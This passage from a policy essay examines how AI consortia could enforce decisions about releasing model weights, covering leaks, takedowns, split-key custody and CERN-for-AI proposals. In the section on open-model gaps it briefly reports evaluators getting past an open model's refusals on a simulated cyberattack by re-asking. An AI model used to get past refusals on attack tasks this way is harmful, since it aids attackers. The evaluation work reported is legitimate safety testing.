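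One site also cannot enforce its ban on another. In 2025 Civitai, under pressure from payment companies, banned models designed to imitate real people. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Pressure from payment companies led to a ban that complaints about abuse had not, but only on Civitai, which depended on those companies.

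Takedown notices are still useful to developers, even when the legal claim behind them is doubtful. American law protects a host from liability for its users' copyright violations if it promptly removes material after a proper notice. A host that refuses takes on legal risk for one user's file, so it will usually comply. The developer can therefore reduce casual downloads quickly without first proving that it owns the weights. A developer with a weak claim, as Stability's may have been, can do the same. Hugging Face waited for a formal request, which protected Runway from having its model removed because of an accusation alone.

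### Did anyone have a real chance of control?

During the argument over version 1.5, one commenter wrote that "the genie was already out of the bottle" once version 1.4 was public. On this view, these cases show that nobody can control an AI model that other people want. The usual reply is that the groups never really tried to control their models, since they had no clear agreement beforehand and no single custodian.

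That reply fits Stable Diffusion well. Two companies and a university group shared the work, at least two of them could publish the model, and no public agreement required them to wait. A signed agreement might have stopped Runway, an identifiable company with investors and a reputation, but it would not have prevented a leak by an anonymous researcher, like the one that had already happened in August.

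The reply doesn't fit LLaMA or Mistral's model, because each had one owner and Meta's terms were clear. Both companies gave copies to outsiders, and a single recipient was enough to defeat the terms. The more accurate objection is that the companies gave up control of the weights when they sent them out. An agreement let them blame whoever released the weights, if they could identify that person, but it didn't restore their control.

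Stability's later record is evidence against the claim that control is impossible. In November 2023 it offered Stable Diffusion 1.6 only through its own servers, and according to Smith, it still had not published the weights two years later. It also stopped offering versions 1 and 2 through its developer service.

Few people may have wanted to steal version 1.6, since similar models were free. A model that many people want is harder to keep on one company's servers. NovelAI, which ran a popular image generator based on Stable Diffusion, kept its improved weights private until someone broke into its systems in October 2022 and leaked them. In a dispute over the stolen code, Stability then banned the developer of the most widely used Stable Diffusion interface from its online community. Mostaque acknowledged that the developer could go elsewhere. The interface, Automatic1111, stayed on GitHub,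 and aki0327 was using it when Runway's page disappeared.

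## Which means of enforcement could an AI consortium borrow?

Physics collaborations and genome funders could usually hold members to a decision because the members still needed something from them, such as a detector, next year's grant or a place on the author list. A partner who already has a full copy of a model's weights may need nothing more from the consortium. The table compares eight means of enforcement with this difference in mind.

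| Means | Where it worked | AI counterpart | What weakens it there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce equipment | LHC experiments: members stay because they can't build another detector | Time on a supercomputer | A partner with the weights no longer needs the supercomputer |
| Grant conditions | Human Genome Project: early release became normal, though not always daily | Public money or computing time with terms attached | Public funders usually favour release, and their influence fades after the last payment |
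| Authorship | ALICE: members wait for approval before publishing | Names on the model's paper | Company staff depend on their employer for pay and promotion |
| Exclusion | Human Genome Project: Germany ended its companies' early access to sequence data | Losing a place in the next project | A former partner can build on models that anyone can download |
| Revocable access | NIH's dbGaP: a Yale-led team retracted a paper that broke an embargo | Accounts on a hosted model | Nobody can revoke a downloaded copy |
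| Hosting | Hugging Face: it blocked GPT-4chan, after more than 1,000 downloads | Removing a model's page | Other sites and file-sharing networks keep copies |
| Licence | Civitai: it suspended Stable Diffusion 3 models until Stability clarified its terms | Behavioural-use licences | Developers rarely sue, and may not own copyright in the weights |
| Law | Bird flu: Fouchier applied for a Dutch export licence before publishing | Compulsory tests or export controls | Rules stop at borders and can't recall copies |

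### What does a partner still need?

Training a large model can occupy a supercomputer for weeks or months, so whoever allocates the time can set terms. That control weakens once the model is trained, because anyone with a copy and an internet connection can publish it. The larger version of Apertus, with 70 billion parameters, takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits on a memory stick. The computing centre keeps some influence over partners who hope to train another model there, but this will matter more to a university with no machine of its own than to a company that rents thousands of processors.

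Authorship has a similar weakness, because a company engineer's career depends mostly on the employer, which may prefer to launch a model under its own name. Authorship might still restrain the academics in a consortium, but they probably don't have the strongest commercial reasons to defect.

Exclusion hurts members only if the consortium offers something they can't get elsewhere. A consortium that publishes everything immediately offers little that is exclusive, because an expelled partner can download its work like anyone else. It could reserve some benefits for members, such as early hosted access, detailed test results or computing time for the next model. This would make the consortium less open, but it would give members a reason to stay on good terms with it.

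Law is the only means in the table that can bind people who want nothing from the consortium. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for compulsory testing of the most advanced AI and raised the possibility of an international oversight body. The call is not yet law, and governments disagree about how far to go. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington had recently debated a ban and decided against it. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that once a model's weights are public, a supervisor has no company to monitor from within, so most legal checks would have to come before publication.

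### Ostrom's light penalties

The economist Elinor Ostrom studied pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems that users had managed themselves, some for centuries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she found that those that lasted tended to share several features, two of which concern enforcement. The people who monitored users were users themselves or answered to them, and penalties started small and rose with the seriousness of the offence.

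Monitoring often took little effort. On Spanish irrigation canals, the farmer next in line had a strong incentive to watch the farmer taking water. In the Swiss village of Törbel, the official who fined people for grazing too many cows kept half the money. A small first fine showed offenders that somebody had noticed, and reassured everyone else that they were not the only ones obeying the rules.

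Model weights differ from Ostrom's pastures in ways that matter for each feature. An extra cow is visible and eats grass that others wanted, whereas copying a file leaves the original untouched, so nobody may notice. A light first penalty makes sense for the first extra cow, because it does little damage and the grass grows back, but not for a leak that releases the whole model at once. Ostrom's farmers had a reason to enforce the rules because they suffered when their neighbours took too much, but if a consortium publishes a dangerous model, most of the harm will probably fall on people outside it.

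Her findings are more useful for the smaller breaches that may come before a leak, such as sharing a password, making an unrecorded copy or failing to confirm a deletion, as hundreds of institutions did with UK Biobank's data. If a member was late confirming a deletion, a consortium could stop its computing time until it replied, suspend its access to unfinished models if it still didn't, and expel it only if it kept ignoring the requests. Withholding computing time is a good penalty because, as with pasture, one member's use leaves less for the others, so members waiting in the queue would want to know who was breaking the rules.

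### One custodian, paid in instalments

The simplest design is to keep every full copy of the model at one institution, probably the one that runs the computer. Partners supply data, code and tests, and use the model through a hosted service or on site. Contracts can set these terms before work starts. Linåker and colleagues found that AI Singapore, a project at the National University of Singapore, already requires contracts for most outside contributions.

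This leaves fewer places where a leak could start, but it gives the custodian great power over its partners. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that if partners pool their computing and somebody then locks up the weights, they have shared the work but not the power. A custodian that also judges complaints would face the same doubts as GISAID. The contract should therefore oblige the custodian to follow the group's release decision, guarantee members hosted access and send disputes to someone else. Some partners will still refuse to join a project that won't give them a copy, and it is better to find this out before training starts.

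A public computing centre can add pressure by granting computing time in instalments. The application would include a release plan naming who may copy the weights, who runs the tests and who decides on release. The centre would check that partners were following the plan before granting more time. It could also hold back a final payment until after the release decision.

The funder must accept that a decision not to release can count as success. BigScience named openness as a value in its application for computing time, and a project that has promised a public model may look like a failure if it withholds one. A grant could instead pay for a trained model, a published test report and a decision that followed the plan. Otherwise the consortium would have a financial incentive to release the model even when test results gave it a reason not to.

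### Agreeing on the tests before training

Members could also agree which test results would stop a release, and do so before they know which outcome they would prefer, as in a blind analysis. The agreement would have to specify the tests, the threshold for each, who runs them and what happens if the model fails. A model that failed might be released only to approved users, kept on the custodian's servers or trained further.

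Choosing the thresholds will require both value judgements and technical ones. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) considers which parts of AI development a community could govern. It concludes that outside views might improve the choice of tests and thresholds, but that the technical content limits how much control a community can practically have. A large consortium could let all its members decide which harms matter most and leave the design of the tests to specialists.

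The testers should try to remove the model's safeguards, because people who download it will do so too. They should also leave a margin for error. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, says the institute's tests probably underestimate open models slightly, because its staff did not try every way of improving their performance. An attacker with months to work might get more out of a model than the testers did in a week.

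Tests written before training may also miss an ability that nobody expected, so the agreement could let any member who reports new evidence of danger trigger one short pause. Members would then vote on whether to extend it. Because no member would have a permanent veto, one pessimist could not block every release.

### Splitting the key

A consortium that doesn't trust a single custodian can make release depend on several institutions acting together. In *How to Share a Secret* (1979), the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to split a secret so that any group of a chosen size can recover it, while any smaller group learns nothing about it. The consortium would encrypt the weights with a random key and split the key among the institutions, since the key is much shorter than the weights.

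Suppose seven institutions each hold a share and any four can recover the key. A computer hides the key, *s*, in the equation

*f*(*x*) = *s* + *ax* + *bx*² + *cx*³

with *a*, *b* and *c* chosen at random. The first holder receives the value of *f*(1), the second *f*(2), and so on up to *f*(7). Four points are enough to fix an equation of this kind, so any four holders can work it out and calculate *f*(0), which is the key. With only three points, every possible key still fits equally well. (For this to be exactly true, the computer does the arithmetic with remainders after dividing by a large prime number.)

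Releasing the model takes shares from four of the seven holders, so three defectors can't release it, and any four holders can block a release by refusing. If each holder has an independent 2% chance of defecting in a given year, the chance that at least four do so is about one in 190,000. If all seven had full copies instead, the chance of a leak would be 13%. The first figure is too optimistic for real institutions, because one government might be able to demand shares from several of them. Choosing holders in different countries would reduce that risk.

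The number of shares needed is also a voting rule. Requiring six of the seven would satisfy Weitzman's three-quarters majority, but then two lost shares would lock the model permanently. In 2025, a lost key forced the International Association for Cryptologic Research to hold an election again, because counting the votes required keys from all three trustees. The association then decided to require only two of the three for future elections.

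Splitting the key doesn't protect copies of the weights that already exist. During training, the weights are held in the memory of many processors, and the software regularly saves snapshots, called *checkpoints*, in case of a crash. An administrator could copy a checkpoint, and a late one may be nearly as good as the finished model. Whoever generates the key could also keep it, although cryptographers have methods that create the shares without putting the whole key in one place.

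The protection also ends when somebody tests or hosts the model, because this normally requires an unencrypted copy. Whoever runs the machine holding that copy becomes a custodian. If four holders reveal their shares to decrypt the model for a test, anyone who sees the recovered key can decrypt it again. Encryption doesn't stop partners who know the training data and method from training another model, if they can afford the computing.

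Split custody is therefore most useful for a finished model that is waiting for a decision. The consortium could train the model at one guarded site, record who copies each checkpoint, delete the spare copies and then encrypt the rest. Nobody can prove that every spare copy is gone, but fewer people would have had the chance to make one.

### Who would control release in a "CERN for AI"?

Since 2023, several authors have proposed an international laboratory for advanced AI. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) makes the strictest proposal. Its laboratory would be the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and member states would ban such work everywhere else. No rival could then publish first, but the paper deliberately leaves aside whether countries would agree to this.

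*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes four institutions. Some are modeled on nuclear institutions, and another is a US-led partnership in which allied governments and companies would develop AI jointly.

The idea gained political support in Europe when the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, called for a CERN-like body for AI. Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025), in *Building CERN for AI*, give unusually specific answers about who would control release. Their laboratory would choose among three kinds of release as its models became more dangerous:

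| Risk if the weights were public | Who would get the model |
|---|---|
| Acceptable | Everyone, as open source |
| Too grave for open release | Approved firms, which would receive the weights under licence and help fund the research |
| Extreme | Nobody outside, but customers could use it on the laboratory's servers |

A board of independent experts would propose major releases, and a board of political representatives from the member countries would approve them. Each country's voting power could depend partly on how much it had invested, and major decisions could require a weighted supermajority. Companies would advise but not vote. Sensitive work would stay with in-house teams, often in secure facilities. A member that broke the rules, for example by passing on technology without permission, could lose its vote, then its access to sensitive technology, and finally its membership.

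This is much closer to a binding release decision than anything in BigScience's charter. Its weak point is the middle option, which would give every licensed firm a full copy of a model that the laboratory considered too dangerous to publish. Both LLaMA and Mistral's model leaked after their developers gave copies to selected outsiders. Firms with more to lose might guard the weights better than Meta's applicants did, but the laboratory could avoid the risk by hosting these models too. Income from the licences would also give the member countries a financial reason to approve them.

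The proposed laboratory would need €30–35 billion over its first three years. The first such laboratory to be launched will be much smaller. On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative, which will pool public computing and private investment (Élysée, *L'Europe lance EFAI*, 2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the initiative has more than €1 billion in initial funding and that work is expected to start in the second quarter of 2027. The partners' best chance to settle who holds the weights and who can stop a release is before that work starts.

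The Centre for Future Generations, which published the €30–35 billion plan, wants a European laboratory to be free from commercial and geopolitical pressure to "release or perish". Public funding may reduce the commercial pressure, but governments that have spent billions to catch up with America and China will want visible results.

Brundage, who supports a joint AI laboratory, says in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that the biggest obstacle is the lack of a detailed plan that fits the interests of companies and countries. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that AI safety lacks enforcement and political will more than it lacks research. It proposes a treaty banning the most dangerous uses or systems, and then a body to verify compliance, like the one that inspects nuclear sites. The two approaches could work together, since a joint laboratory controls only its own models and a treaty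 could restrain its rivals.

### Is it worth waiting if others will publish soon?

The most practical objection to withholding a model is that someone else will soon publish an equally capable one. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a closed model first matched the scores of today's best open ones. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

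Other estimates are mostly longer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the average gap since January had been four months. On hacking skills, AISI found a gap of 4 to 7 months in July, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the gap at the upper end of AISI's July range. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare for tests they have seen. All these comparisons count from a closed model's release, although its developer may have had it for some time before.

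The objection is right about most models an open consortium is likely to build, because they will probably only match what people can already download. But how long a consortium could delay public access to a new ability depends on the gap between its own model and the next open one, not on the gap between open and closed models. A consortium could delay access for a while by withholding what would be the most capable open model in the world, but not by withholding the tenth most capable.

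A gap of a few months can be useful because, according to AISI, it gives defenders with access to the best closed models time to prepare. After that, attacks may become cheap. One long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with a leading closed model, but an estimated $1.19 with the open DeepSeek V4-Pro, which completed less of the attack. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but AISI got around this by asking again. Even well-funded defenders may need all the time they can get. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, need it to replace the vulnerable cryptography in their own systems.

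The prediction that others will publish can also be self-fulfilling. Joliot's group published in 1939 partly because it expected someone else to, and two AI consortia could each use the other's expected release as an excuse for its own. A sensible rule might let a decision to withhold a model lapse when an independent tester finds a comparable open model, but not when members only expect one to appear.

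### Who chose the gatekeepers, and who checks them?

A second objection is that nobody gave a few scientists or officials the right to decide what everyone else may use. People can run open models privately, adapt them to their own needs and keep using a version that no supplier can change or withdraw. Withholding a model denies these benefits to people who had no say in the decision.

Petropoulos and colleagues would address this by using political representatives, whom voters can hold accountable at least indirectly. That is better than a committee chosen by two companies, but it doesn't help people in countries that don't belong to the laboratory. Richer members could also get more votes, and the political board would have no formal external oversight. The members of one expert board would propose their own successors, subject to the political board's approval.

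Publishing a model without asking anyone, like withholding it, is a decision made for other people, some of whom may be harmed by it. A consortium therefore needs a fair procedure whether it tends to publish or withhold. It could give outsiders seats on the body that sets the thresholds, publish its reasons and let people appeal. These steps would not make a European board legitimate to people in Lagos or Jakarta, but they would give them something specific to challenge.

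The third objection is that secrecy hides mistakes. Some safety research requires access to model weights, and outsiders discovered the abuse images in LAION's dataset only because it was public. Petropoulos and colleagues want secrecy to be the exception, with protection for whistleblowers, public safety assessments and disclosure of what models can do, even during training. They would treat hiding information without a clear security reason as possible grounds for ending a research programme. *Who Can Say No?* recommends that laboratories publish a record of who makes which decisions, because this reveals "governance information rather than capability information".

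A consortium can follow this advice without publishing any weights. It can release the vote, the test results and the dissenters' reasons, leaving out details that would help an attacker. It can also let approved auditors examine the model at the custodian's site. But the custodian or its partners will choose those auditors, and a few auditors will miss problems that thousands of strangers might have found.
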